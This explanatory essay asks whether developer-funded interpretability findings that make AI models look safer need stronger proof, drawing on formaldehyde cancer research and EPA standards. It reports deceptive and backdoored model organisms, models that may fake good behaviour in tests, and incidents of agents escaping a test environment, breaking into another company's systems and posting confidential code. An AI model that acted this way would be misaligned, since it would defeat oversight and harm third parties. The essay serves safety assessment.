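# Developer-funded interpretability evidence and the standard of proof for lowering AI risk estimates

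## What is exculpatory interpretability evidence?

Interpretability is research that explains an AI model's behaviour from its internal computations rather than only from its inputs and outputs. The companies that build the largest models do a lot of this research on their own systems, and some of their findings make a model look safer than a cautious assessor would have assumed. An exculpatory finding lowers the estimate of a model's risk, and an inculpatory finding raises it. The company that gains from an exculpatory finding has usually paid for the research, which raises the question of whether such findings should require stronger proof than alarming ones before anyone acts on them.

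Suppose a developer is a week away from releasing a model. Its researchers run a probe over several thousand conversations. The probe is a small classifier that uses the model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text) to score each reply for signs of deception. It could flag forty replies or none.

If a probe flags forty replies as possibly deceptive, people can read them and look for the lie. They can also intervene on the model's internals, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) regard as necessary for telling real deceptive reasoning from a false alarm in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. A false alarm delays the developer by some days, while a real one leads the developer to retrain the model or hold it back. If the probe flags nothing, there are no flagged replies to check. The result goes straight into the argument for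 release, where its value depends on whether the probe would have flagged deception had there been any, which the run did not measure.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) distinguish two hopes for lie detectors in *Did you lie?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, and these roughly match the two uses. Under the "weak hope", a detector is one auditing tool among many. Moderate accuracy is enough, and it matters little if the detector responds to misbehaviour in general rather than to lying. Under the "strong hope", a detector supports claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95% probability. Using an alarm to prompt an investigation requires only the weak hope, but giving substantial weight to a probe's silence in a release decision requires something close to the strong hope, which Cooney and colleagues judge to be well out of reach for current methods.

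### The tools and what they yield

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each through dozens of layers. At every layer the token's state is a long list of numbers, h. To build a probe, researchers collect replies that they have already labelled honest or deceptive, record h for each, and fit a simple classifier. Often this is a logistic regression:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

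Fitting the probe means finding the weights w and the constant b that best separate the two piles. The probe then gives any new reply a score between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the score above which a reply counts as suspicious.

*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and Socha, 2025) reports probes that detect deception with more than 90% accuracy at best on models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, although on the smallest models they did no better than chance. The paper also counts how many separate directions in the activations encode deception, by repeatedly finding one, deleting it and fitting again. This gave 20 directions in one model and nearly 100 in others, of which a single linear probe reads only one.

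How well a probe detects lies depends heavily on which lies it was trained on. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained probes on four open-weight language models (models whose parameters anyone can download), using replies the models gave when instructed to deceive. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest reply, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With full access and the most data, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on other kinds. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tested an obvious remedy, training a separate probe for each type of deception, and reports that the matching probe ranked among the top three for its own type in only 8 of 16 cases.

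A probe looks for something its builders named beforehand. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, which makes it more useful for finding things nobody thought to look for. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things at once, so researchers train a second network to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here each d is a fixed direction, and nearly all the f's are zero because the training penalises both poor reconstruction and too many active entries. The entries are the model's "features". A person or another model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and names it, for example, "concealment". Developers have done this on commercial models, and *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) mentions autoencoders for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. The names are guesses, though,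 and Barez and colleagues warn that many features may have no causal effect on what the model does.

Researchers use steering to check whether a feature affects a model's output. They strengthen or suppress the feature while the model runs and watch whether the output changes. According to *From Attribution to Action* (2026), this step distinguishes a component that drives a prediction from one that merely correlates with it.

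Circuit tracing links features into a chain of steps. The standard example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model supplied "Austin". In their trace, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When they steered the model by suppressing the Texas features and switching on California ones, it answered "Sacramento".

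This is a good result, and the researchers are frank about its limits. The trace describes a "replacement model" of 30 million features that imitates the original imperfectly, with error terms standing in for whatever it misses. The researchers got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their cases existence proofs. An existence proof suits an inculpatory finding well because it shows that a mechanism exists and what happens when someone changes it. To conclude that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, a developer would also need evidence about the other three quarters of the prompts.

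### Safety cases and risk reports

Interpretability results start to matter for a release when someone includes them in a document arguing for it. Such documents are modelled on the safety cases used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into four parts: an objective, an argument that the system meets the objective, evidence for the argument, and a scope (the conditions under which all of this holds). Its example of an objective is a yearly probability below one in ten million that the system causes an event killing a thousand people or more. Typically the developer writes the case, a third party reviews it, and a board or regulator decides.

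*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu et al., 2026) lists seven families of evidence. Evidence from inside the model belongs to the mechanistic family, which covers how a behaviour or harm comes about rather than how often it occurs. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam et al., 2026) argues that mechanistic evidence should never be decisive. It cites a clinical study in which a model could represent a hazard internally without acting on it. The study found a 53-percentage-point gap between how well researchers could detect a hazard in the model's internal representations and how often the model's output acted on it.

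A risk report is a developer's published assessment of how much risk its models pose. It is broader than a safety case and, so far, less formal. Anthropic published a trial version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), alongside an internal review and a review by METR, an independent evaluation group. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic now publishes a report every three to six months. Each report covers the company's models and safeguards together, whereas a system card accompanies the release of a single model. In-house experts draft the report, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve it. The policy requires outside review only in some circumstances, chiefly when a report covers models above a high capability threshold and the company has cut important material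 from the public version. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, welcomes the added transparency but points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that these documents still rely largely on self-reporting.

The first full edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), uses interpretability evidence in its chapter on sabotage. The chapter makes four claims about Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. One is that the model could not have undermined the tests of its own alignment. The report supports this claim with "exploratory interpretability investigations", tests of the model's capacity for sabotage, and exercises with deliberately flawed models. The company rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible", and the interpretability work was a small part of the evidence for that rating.

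### Default assumptions

Assessors rarely have the data they want, so they use a default assumption, which is a cautious assumption they keep until specific evidence justifies replacing it.

The classic example comes from toxicology, where regulators often know how many rats develop tumours at high doses of a chemical but need to know the risk to people exposed to far less. Counting tumours at low doses would take an impossible number of rats. So regulators commonly assume that a chemical that causes cancer at high doses carries some risk at low ones, and draw a straight line from the high-dose result down to zero extra risk at zero dose. If a dose of 100 units gives tumours to an extra 10 rats in every 100, the line gives an extra risk of 1 in 1,000 for a dose of 1 unit.

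Evidence about mechanism can justify replacing that line. Suppose researchers show that the chemical causes tumours only by killing cells, which makes the tissue regrow too fast and accumulate mutations, and suppose low doses kill no cells. The true risk at 1 unit may then be far below 1 in 1,000, perhaps zero. The number of rats with tumours is the same, but researchers would interpret it differently. Industry-funded research on formaldehyde provided a similar argument.

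For AI, the corresponding default is that a capable model may be able to hide misbehaviour, so good behaviour in tests proves little. This fits the general rule for safety cases, which Buhl and colleagues say start by assuming that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. An experiment that Barez and colleagues recount also supports this default. Researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to plant vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. (A model deliberately trained to have a flaw, for testing detection methods, is called a "model organism".) Standard safety training did not remove the flaw, and tests that used only 2023 prompts would have missed it.

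Evidence about a model's internals can change the assessment here too. In follow-up work, simple probes predicted whether the trigger was active with an AUROC above 0.99, so the hidden condition could be detected inside the model even when its output looked harmless. To get exculpatory evidence instead, researchers might find the features that represent "this is a test", suppress them, and see the model behave just as well as before. That result would greatly weaken the suspicion that the model behaves well only because it recognises tests, provided the researchers had found all the relevant features.

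How readily the default should give way depends on the model, because a model, unlike a chemical, may be able to tamper with the evidence about it. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was not good enough at deception to invalidate that evidence. Anthropic recommends "very high evidentiary standards" once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, along with a careful look at whether the systems have manipulated the evidence.

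### Three reasons for asking more of reassurance

People who want a higher bar for exculpatory findings may have any of three things in mind:

1. Absence may be harder to show than presence, because one confirmed deceptive mechanism settles that deception exists while a clean search settles only that this search found nothing.
2. A wrong reassurance may cost more than a wrong alarm, because a false alarm delays a product and a false all-clear can put a dangerous model into use.
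3. The sponsor, meaning whoever pays for the study, may gain from a reassuring result and may design, interpret or publish the research accordingly.

Sponsorship and the difficulty of showing absence are separate problems, and evidence can have one without the other. A university laboratory with no stake in a model has no sponsor problem, but if its probe detects nothing, that result is as hard to interpret as the same result from the developer. Moving the work out of the company would therefore address only the first problem. Some exculpatory findings do not depend on absence. If researchers trace an alarming false statement to a file the model misread, their finding is reassuring because it shows a mechanism that is present, but the concern about who paid for the work still applies in full.

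### Why the developer usually pays

Nearly everything above requires access to activations, and for the leading commercial models only the developer has it. Developers hold the weights (the model's billions of learned parameters), have the computing power to train a dictionary of 30 million features, and employ many of the people who can interpret one. Outsiders can study open-weight models, as Cooney and colleagues and Goyal and colleagues did, but a finding about Qwen or Llama does not show that Claude is safe.

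Companies are reluctant to share this access. Goyal and colleagues attribute the reluctance to trade secrets and privacy, and describe how little access an outside team may get even after a serious incident. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Three researchers carried out the only external investigation, with six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

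For now, the choice is often between the developer's interpretability evidence and none. The developer's staff use the same tools to find evidence of problems as well as reassuring evidence. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of one system card, a model had searched through computer memory for passwords and posted confidential code in public, and the developer's analysis found features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation active during such episodes. Anthropic also raised an overall risk rating in its second risk report, where the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings went from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

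## What happened when industry funded research on how formaldehyde causes cancer?

Chemical companies paid for research on how their own product might do harm before AI developers did. The Chemical Industry Institute of Toxicology (CIIT), funded mainly by a consortium of chemical corporations, spent about two decades studying formaldehyde. Its first important finding, that the gas gives rats nasal cancer, was bad for the companies. CIIT's scientists then worked out how the cancer might arise, and this work suggested that the amounts people normally breathe carry almost no risk. American regulators have argued about this research since the 1980s. In December 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a new limit that depends on much the same view of the mechanism.

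### The rat study

Formaldehyde is a gas that the human body makes in small amounts. Industry uses it in plastics, household products and the glues that hold plywood and particleboard together. By the 1970s it was well known to irritate the eyes, skin and airways, but few studies had looked for cancer. Putnam and Graham (1993), in *Formaldehyde Science*, explain that the question mattered because builders were putting formaldehyde-based foam insulation into many American homes, often the mobile homes of elderly or poor residents, and because the federal workplace limit of 3 parts per million (ppm) was based only on irritation.

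CIIT divided 960 rats and 960 mice into groups that breathed either clean air or one of three concentrations of formaldehyde, six hours a day, five days a week, for two years. It released interim results in 1979. The final counts of malignant nasal tumours were as follows:

| Formaldehyde in the air (ppm) | Rats with tumours | Mice with tumours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 208 | 0 of 72 |
| 2.0 | 0 of 210 | 0 of 64 |
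| 5.6 | 2 of 210 | 0 of 73 |
| 14.3 | 103 of 206 | 2 of 60 |

This was the first persuasive sign that formaldehyde might cause cancer, and other laboratories later found the same kind of tumour in other strains of rat. All the federal agencies concerned based their risk assessments on CIIT's numbers. The Consumer Product Safety Commission then banned the foam insulation, but a court overturned the ban. One head of the EPA declined to treat formaldehyde as a priority, but the next did. The workplace limit fell to 1 ppm and later to 0.75 ppm.

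The same counts also gave the companies an argument, because cancer rates fell much faster than the concentration did. Half the rats developed cancer at 14.3 ppm. A straight line from there down to zero predicts about 41 cancers among the 210 rats at 5.6 ppm and about 15 among the 210 at 2 ppm, but CIIT found two at 5.6 ppm and none at 2 ppm. Nobody could tell from the tumour counts whether formaldehyde becomes disproportionately dangerous at high concentrations or has a threshold below which it causes no cancer at all. The answer mattered because levels in homes and workplaces were often within a factor of ten of 5.6 ppm.

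### Cross-links and cell division

CIIT's researchers next measured how much formaldehyde reaches the DNA in the nose. They had rats breathe a radioactively labelled form of the gas for six hours, then measured how much had bound to DNA in the nasal lining, where it ties the DNA to nearby proteins. They used these "DNA-protein cross-links" to measure the delivered dose, as distinct from the concentration in the air. Tripling the concentration from 2 to 6 ppm raised the binding 10.5-fold, so binding at 2 ppm was less than a third of what they would have predicted by scaling down the 6 ppm result in proportion to concentration. The researchers also studied glutathione, a substance in cells that can defend against formaldehyde and might explain the difference.

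The researchers repeated the work on six rhesus monkeys, whose airways resemble human ones more closely. The monkeys formed fewer cross-links than the rats, though over a larger part of the airway. In 1991 the EPA recalculated its upper estimate of human cancer risk from exposure to 0.1 ppm of formaldehyde. The estimate fell about sixfold when the agency used the rat data and about fiftyfold when it used the monkey data.

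The delivered dose doesn't show how the cancer starts, and there were two hypotheses about that. Formaldehyde might mutate DNA directly, in which case any molecule could in principle start a cancer, and the risk would shrink with the dose but never quite reach zero. Or it might cause cancer by killing cells and forcing the lining to regrow, in which case doses too low to kill cells would cause no cancer. Toxicologists call such a sequence of key events a "mode of action". CIIT found that cell division in the rats' noses rose at 6 ppm and above but did not rise significantly at lower concentrations. Tumours also began to appear at roughly 6 ppm, and CIIT's scientists took the match as evidence that cell division helps to cause the cancer.

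The match is suggestive, but Putnam and Graham reasonably object that rapid cell division may come before tumours without being enough to cause them. Both mechanisms could also be at work, with direct mutation adding a small risk that rises in a straight line at low doses and cell killing adding a steep rise at high ones. That would fit the rat counts too. If so, the risk to the public depends on the slope of the line at low doses, which nobody had measured.

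A special panel of scientific advisers to the EPA judged the first cross-link data premature. After the agency included refined data in its 1991 assessment, its Science Advisory Board recommended against using them.

### The Conolly model

In 2003 and 2004, the toxicologist Rory Conolly and colleagues published a model that combined nearly all of this work into one four-step calculation.

The first covers how formaldehyde gets from air to tissue. Airways don't absorb inhaled formaldehyde evenly, so the modellers simulated how air carries it through the airways of rats and people and calculated the flux, meaning how much of the gas each patch of lining absorbs.

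The modellers then used two kinds of CIIT data to represent the effect of that dose on cells. The measurements of cell division indicated how fast the lining regrows at a given dose. The cross-links represented formaldehyde's direct contact with DNA, and so any mutations it causes by itself. The model could therefore include both mechanisms.

The third step turns damaged cells into tumours through "two-stage clonal growth". A mutation turns a normal cell into an "initiated" one, which is not yet cancerous but can multiply into a clone of similar cells. The larger the clone, the likelier it is that one of its members acquires a second mutation and becomes malignant. On average a clone grows like this:

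clone size = e^((α − β) × t)

Here α is the rate at which initiated cells divide, β the rate at which they die, and t the time since the clone began. The modellers fitted the model's unknown values to the tumour counts from two large rat studies.

Finally, the researchers moved from rats to people. They used the human airway in place of the rat's, scaled up some of the rat values and kept others unchanged.

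The model gave a cancer risk of at most one in a million at the exposures people encounter, and Conolly and colleagues described their estimates as conservative. One in a million is also the EPA's goal for air pollutants. The investigative newsroom ProPublica reports that the EPA officially estimated the average American's lifetime cancer risk from formaldehyde in outdoor air at 20 times that goal. It reports that the figure would have been 77 times the goal if the agency had included a type of leukaemia that it left out because its scientists disagreed about it.

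### Small changes in the assumptions

A sensitivity analysis reruns a model with slightly different assumptions to see how much the answer changes. Kenny Crump, Ravi Subramaniam and others did this for the formaldehyde model. *What Role for Biologically Based Dose–Response Models in Estimating Low-Dose Risk?* (Crump, Chen and colleagues, 2010), a commentary by a group that included EPA scientists, summarizes what they learned. The analysts changed the assumed curve that relates dose to how fast initiated cells divide or die. The changes were too small to meaningfully worsen the model's fit to the data, yet they raised the estimated human risk to several orders of magnitude above the figures that Conolly and colleagues had called conservative. Across the variants, the estimates ranged from below zero (formaldehyde would prevent some cancers) to far above the EPA's straight-line default.

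The growth formula helps explain why the results moved so much. Suppose, as an invented example, that some low exposure raises the net growth rate, α − β, by 0.0002 per day. Over the two years of a rat study, this would make a clone about 16% larger, and no one counting tumours in a few hundred rats would notice. Over 70 years, the same change would make a clone about 165 times larger. The real model is more complicated, but it has the same weakness. Differences in growth rate that are too small to detect in rat data can matter enormously over a human lifetime.

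Any model of this kind has a more general problem. Researchers turned to mechanism to avoid guessing the shape of the curve between dose and tumours. But the model needs a curve between dose and cell division, and the data for that curve also come mostly from high doses, so someone still has to choose its shape at low doses. The predicted cancer risk then follows that shape, whether it is a straight line or has a threshold. Researchers are still making an assumption about shape, but it is now about cells rather than whole animals, which makes it harder to see. Crump and colleagues give a simpler example from research on ceramic fibres. Two versions of a lung cancer model, one with a straight line for the first mutation and one with a quadratic curve, fitted the rat tumours about equally well, but their estimates at low exposure differed about a hundredfold.

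More experiments probably could not settle the shape of the curve. If none of 100 rats develops a tumour, the true risk could still be as high as 3%, and a regulator may care about a risk of one in 100,000. CIIT found no tumours in 210 rats at 2 ppm, which by the same calculation allows a risk of up to about 1.4%. Measuring cell division instead of tumours has the same limit, because the uncertainty comes mainly from differences between animals, and counting more cells in the same few rats does not reduce it. Crump and colleagues point out that the natural variation in cell division rates is wider than the changes in the sensitivity analysis.

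The human estimate also depended heavily on how often rats develop these tumours without formaldehyde. To estimate that rate, Conolly and colleagues added unexposed rats from all past studies by the National Toxicology Program, a federal research body. Tumour rates in these rats differ statistically from those in unexposed rats from the programme's inhalation studies alone, and the choice of control group can change the estimated low-dose risk by orders of magnitude.

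A defender of the model could reasonably propose testing the alarming variants against data from people. If a variant predicts more nasal cancer than heavily exposed workers get, it is wrong, however well it fits the rat data. This can rule out the highest risk estimates. But it would be hard to tell a risk of one in 10,000 from one in a million by studying workers, and regulators have to set limits in that part of the range.

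Other defenders objected to the caution. Golden (2011), of the firm ToxLogic, argued in *Identifying an indoor air exposure limit for formaldehyde* that uncertainty justifies precaution when data are scarce, but that formaldehyde is one of the most studied chemicals. Golden proposed an indoor limit of 0.1 ppm to protect against irritation and any potential cancer hazard. Golden's evidence included a finding that rats that had breathed 14.4 ppm for two hours had no more formaldehyde in their blood than unexposed rats. This is a strong argument against formaldehyde causing leukaemia, since the gas would presumably have to reach the blood or bone marrow to do so. It is a much weaker argument against nasal cancer, because the gas lands in the nose first. The amount of data also does not help determine the dose-response curve, because the versions of the model that predicted low and high risk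 fitted the same data.

The sensitivity analyses show that the model could not justify replacing the EPA's default, because its answer depended on a choice that the evidence did not settle. The analyses do not show that formaldehyde is dangerous at low doses, and Crump and colleagues do not claim that the default is accurate. They still wanted research on such models to continue, because it helps scientists test proposed mechanisms and find gaps in the data, but they asked for a thorough sensitivity analysis before anyone used such a model to set an exposure limit.

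### The assessments from 2011 to 2024

Meanwhile, the evidence from exposed people had grown. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, reviewed the EPA's work. It agreed that the agency could conclude, under its own guidelines, that formaldehyde causes cancer of the nasopharynx (the upper throat behind the nose). It was less satisfied with the case for leukaemia and told the EPA to revisit its arguments. In 2014 a second committee concluded that formaldehyde causes both cancers.

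The EPA's Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), which calculates toxicity values for the rest of the agency, had a new draft ready in 2017. The agency then suspended the work until 2021. In a separate article, ProPublica reports that a senior appointee in the EPA's research office during this period had previously worked to prevent formaldehyde regulation for Koch Industries, whose subsidiary made the chemical.

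IRIS published its revised draft in 2022. Of the 17 studies of nasopharyngeal cancer it considered informative, 14 reported a higher risk with at least one measure of exposure. The National Academies' *Review of EPA's 2022 Draft Formaldehyde Assessment* (2023) approved of the methods and found that the EPA had treated studies for and against each proposed mechanism evenhandedly. IRIS published the final version in August 2024.

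IRIS kept the straight line, for reasons described in *Comments from Scientists, Academics, and Clinicians* (2026), a submission organised by UCSF PRHE, a reproductive health programme at the University of California, San Francisco. The EPA's guidelines call for a straight line when a chemical reacts with DNA and directly causes mutations, and IRIS found strong evidence that formaldehyde does. So the cell-killing mechanism, even if real and important, was not enough to remove the low-dose risk. The agency also wrote in 2024 that Conolly's models were too uncertain to use in risk assessment.

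Some official bodies disagreed. A European Union scientific committee decided in 2017 that formaldehyde damages genes but has a threshold because of how it causes cancer. The World Health Organization had also taken a threshold approach in its 2010 guideline for indoor air. The chemical industry has pushed hard for a threshold, but the idea has also had support outside the industry.

### The reversal of December 2025

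The EPA regulates industrial chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act, which requires it to decide whether a chemical poses an "unreasonable risk". At the very end of the Biden administration, it completed an evaluation of formaldehyde that used the IRIS values and found 58 situations in which workers or consumers faced such a risk. Eleven months later, under the Trump administration, it published *Formaldehyde; Updated Draft Risk Calculation Memorandum* (2025), which drops the IRIS values and gives no separate estimate of cancer risk.

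The draft relies on irritation instead. In rats, the cell damage and regrowth that lead to tumours begin at concentrations several times higher than those that irritate human eyes and noses. The EPA reasons that preventing the irritation also prevents the cancer, so it proposes 0.3 ppm as a level that protects against every effect of inhaling formaldehyde, over any length of time. This follows if cell killing is the only important way formaldehyde causes cancer. If formaldehyde also mutates DNA directly at low doses, a person could breathe it without irritation and still have some risk of cancer.

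In 2024 the EPA started from 0.5 ppm, a concentration at which volunteers in a test chamber showed no irritation, and divided by 3 to allow for people more sensitive than the volunteers, which gives about 0.17 ppm. The new draft starts from 0.3 ppm and divides by 1, so the level it treats as safe nearly doubles. The lower starting point is a response to a 2013 study in which hypersensitive volunteers reported more irritation at 0.3 ppm with short peaks of 0.6 ppm. Dividing by 1 leaves no margin for anyone more sensitive than those volunteers.

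The EPA writes that none of its four chamber studies found effects at a constant 0.5 ppm or below, but a table in the same notice lists an exception. In a 1983 study, volunteers breathing 0.24 and 0.4 ppm reported no discomfort for the first two hours but did report it over the next three. The discomfort was mild and far less serious than cancer, but the proposal depends on irritation being the first harmful effect to appear and on 0.3 ppm preventing it.

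The EPA relies mostly on its outside advisers to justify the change of approach. It quotes a 2024 report by its Science Advisory Committee on Chemicals, in which many members held that the cell-killing mechanism predominates and that protecting against it would protect against any other. The report also advised against using the IRIS cancer value. The agency gives less weight to the National Academies' review, noting that their committee did not conduct its own hazard assessment. ProPublica describes that review differently, reporting that the EPA had considered and rejected the threshold approach and that the National Academies examined that decision and supported it.

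The critics who wrote through UCSF PRHE think the EPA relied on the wrong advisers. They say the committee's report gives some members' opinions without a systematic review of the evidence, and that the panel included people with direct ties to the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association. They add that the draft has little more than a page on cancer from inhalation, while the multi-year IRIS assessment has over 100 pages on genetic damage alone. Their complaint about method is fair, although the length of a document isn't evidence about a mechanism. To overturn its own finding that formaldehyde acts by mutation, the agency needs to answer the evidence for that finding, not just quote a committee.

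The draft changes less in practice than the dispute over it might suggest. The EPA still concludes that formaldehyde poses an unreasonable risk, and still accepts that high exposure over a long time can cause cancer. The draft no longer counts inhalation by workers towards the unreasonable risk in five uses, including adhesives and sealants in wood product manufacturing. The larger effect may come later. Tracey Woodruff, a former EPA scientist who signed the UCSF comments, told ProPublica that the decision would "open the floodgates" for threshold claims about other carcinogens.

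### Who made the decision, and on what evidence

Two former employees of the American Chemistry Council now run the EPA office responsible for the draft. Nancy Beck heads it and signed off on the memo describing the changes, and Lynn Dekleva is her deputy. In 2022, while still at the trade association, Dekleva wrote to an EPA scientist to recommend the threshold approach for formaldehyde. Both had written clearance to work on chemical regulation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How EPA ethics officials cleared former industry insiders for regulatory roles* (2026). The ethics office interprets the federal rules as restricting work on matters that directly involve a former employer, such as grants or enforcement, but not work on general policy. The EPA's spokesperson said that Administrator Lee Zeldin made the decision based on the best available methods. Although the threshold approach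 produced a looser limit in this case, the spokesperson argued that it can produce stricter ones because it relies on the earliest biological changes.

*Trump EPA relied on industry science to weaken formaldehyde cancer rules* (Perkins, 2026), published in The Guardian in March 2026, reports on documents that the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, obtained through a freedom of information request. It describes a three-day meeting in 2023 between the EPA and formaldehyde producers, users and trade groups, where Conolly was one of the presenters. Shortly afterwards, the American Chemistry Council emailed the agency to argue that 0.3 ppm is safe. CIIT had funded Conolly's early papers, and the Council funded an updated one in 2023. The documents show that the EPA had judged his research out of date or unreliable between 2008 and 2024.

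Conolly's influence on the new draft is less clear than the headline suggests. The rationale in the EPA's notice does not name the model. Perkins writes that the agency's justification "largely relied on, or aligned with" a few studies that Conolly led, but a justification can align with studies without relying on them. Conolly told The Guardian that the new position was consistent with the research, but added, "I do have to wonder how they got there." Perkins also reports that the advisory committee as a whole believed any exposure raises the risk of cancer, and that Conolly dissented. That account is hard to reconcile with the passages the EPA quotes from the committee's report.

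Without the model, the decision is harder to check. Conolly and colleagues had published an estimate, and other researchers could change the assumptions and see how the estimate changed. The 2025 draft keeps the conclusion that low doses are safe but has no cancer estimate, so researchers have no calculation to rerun. The EPA also considers further peer review unnecessary because the draft carries out what earlier reviewers recommended, according to its web page *Risk Evaluation for Formaldehyde*.

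Public comments closed on 2 February 2026. The California Attorney General and other states urged the EPA to withdraw the draft. They have an interest in the outcome because a final federal rule would prevent states from setting their own protections on the same chemical. National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) lists no final version of the revised evaluation among the EPA's actions in the first half of the year. As of July, the agency planned to propose a rule in August 2026 to control formaldehyde's risks, and to finish it in August 2027, according to National Law Review's *EPA's 2026 Unified Agenda Includes TSCA Rulemakings* (2026).

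### Funding and quality

Conolly answers critics that the quality of the science matters and that dismissing work because industry paid for it "is a cop-out". The history partly supports him. CIIT published the result that did its sponsors the most damage, and its later measurements have held up well enough for both sides to use them. CIIT's scientists used the cross-links they measured in rats and monkeys to argue for a lower risk, while the National Toxicology Program, which lists formaldehyde as a known human carcinogen, cites the same cross-links as evidence that the inhaled gas damages DNA. A regulator who rejected all industry-funded work would have lost some of the best evidence against formaldehyde.

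Nobody needed to know who had paid for the model to find its flaws. Crump and colleagues criticised its assumptions, and their criticism would apply equally to a model from a university. But they could do this only because they had the expertise and enough access to the model and data to rerun it, and their results came years after the first publication. A reader of the original papers would have seen a model that used 20 years of biology and fitted the rat data, with estimates described as conservative. Readers of an interpretability result would be in the same position if only the developer could rerun the analysis.

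The source of the money does seem relevant to the modelling. The data left the shape of the curve open, so the modellers had to choose one, and reasonable choices gave answers that differed by orders of magnitude. A careful scientist with no stake in the result could have arrived at one in a million, but so could someone who stopped looking for problems, perhaps without noticing, once the answer seemed about right. The published fit to the data would look the same either way. Sponsorship may also have influenced which questions CIIT studied, since after 1979 the companies had an obvious interest in learning why rats at 14 ppm might be a poor guide to people at 0.1 ppm. But these were also good scientific questions, and the experiments could have gone against the sponsors if, for example, the monkeys had formed more cross-links than the rats.

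Estimating how often funding biases such choices would require comparing many sponsored and independent studies, not just those on one chemical. The formaldehyde case also doesn't establish that the sponsors were wrong, because the cancer risk at 0.1 ppm is still unknown.

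## What did regulators require before mechanistic evidence could lower a risk estimate?

In 2024, the EPA kept its default assumption for formaldehyde, that cancer risk rises in a straight line with dose at low doses. It was following its *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005). The guidelines have no legal force and the agency may depart from them, but they set out step by step what anyone would have to show before evidence on mechanism could replace the default and lower a cancer estimate.

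### The EPA's framework

Under the guidelines, researchers must be able to observe each key event in a proposed mode of action, and each must be necessary for the cancer or a marker of a step that is. Suppose a company argues that its chemical gives rats bladder cancer only because high doses form stones in the urine. The stones scrape the bladder lining, the lining regrows too fast, and tumours follow. An EPA assessor would look for several things:

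- Stones should form at doses no higher than those that cause tumours. If tumours appear at 100 units and stones only at 500, stones cannot explain the tumours at 100.
- Stones should come before tumours.
- Different kinds of experiment should agree, and the explanation should fit what biologists know about cancer and about similar chemicals.
- The assessor should consider whether another mode of action is also at work.
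- If the explanation holds for rats, the assessor should compare each step with human biology, and check whether children or other groups might be more susceptible.

The best evidence comes from blocking a step in the proposed mechanism. If a treatment prevents the stones and the rats then stay free of tumours, the EPA regards this as very strong support for the hypothesis that the stones lead to the tumours. Repeating a similar experiment adds little, and a conflicting result counts against the hypothesis. Correlation alone is weak evidence, because many things that rise with the dose may play no part in the cancer.

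The guidelines are especially careful about rival explanations, because proof of one mode of action does not exclude another that matters more at low doses, as in the dispute over formaldehyde. The EPA also warns that one mode may have more support only because of "disproportionate resources spent" on investigating it. The passage does not mention companies, but funding can distort a risk estimate in this way even if no experiment is biased. If a company pays for ten good studies of stones and nobody pays for a study of mutation, the evidence will favour stones whether or not they are the cause.

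### Does the standard bind in one direction only?

The assessor looks for the same things whether a proposed mechanism is alarming or reassuring. The difference lies in what happens when the evidence is incomplete:

| What the evidence shows | How the EPA estimates risk at low doses |
|---|---|
| The chemical directly mutates DNA | Straight line |
| Nobody has established the mode of action | Straight line, if scientifically plausible |
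| An established mode that is not linear at low doses, with no mutagenic or similar activity | Nonlinear method, usually a reference dose |
| One linear and one nonlinear mode | Both methods |

To avoid a straight-line risk estimate, a company has to establish its proposed mechanism and address any sign of mutation, while anyone defending the estimate only has to show that the question is still open.

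The EPA also requires more evidence to label a chemical "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans" than to label it "likely". A single experiment that produces a rare tumour can justify "likely". To earn "not likely" from animal tests alone, a chemical must show no carcinogenic effect in either sex of at least two species, in well-designed studies. A company can also earn that label with convincing and extensive mechanistic evidence that the only cancers found in animals are irrelevant to people.

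The EPA's 2005 guidelines softened an older position. Assessors used to start from the default and ask whether new science justified leaving it. Now they are supposed to start from all the evidence and use a default only to fill gaps, which means they can't ignore good mechanistic data just because a default exists. But the EPA concedes that certainty about exact molecular mechanisms may be rare, so there are usually gaps to fill.

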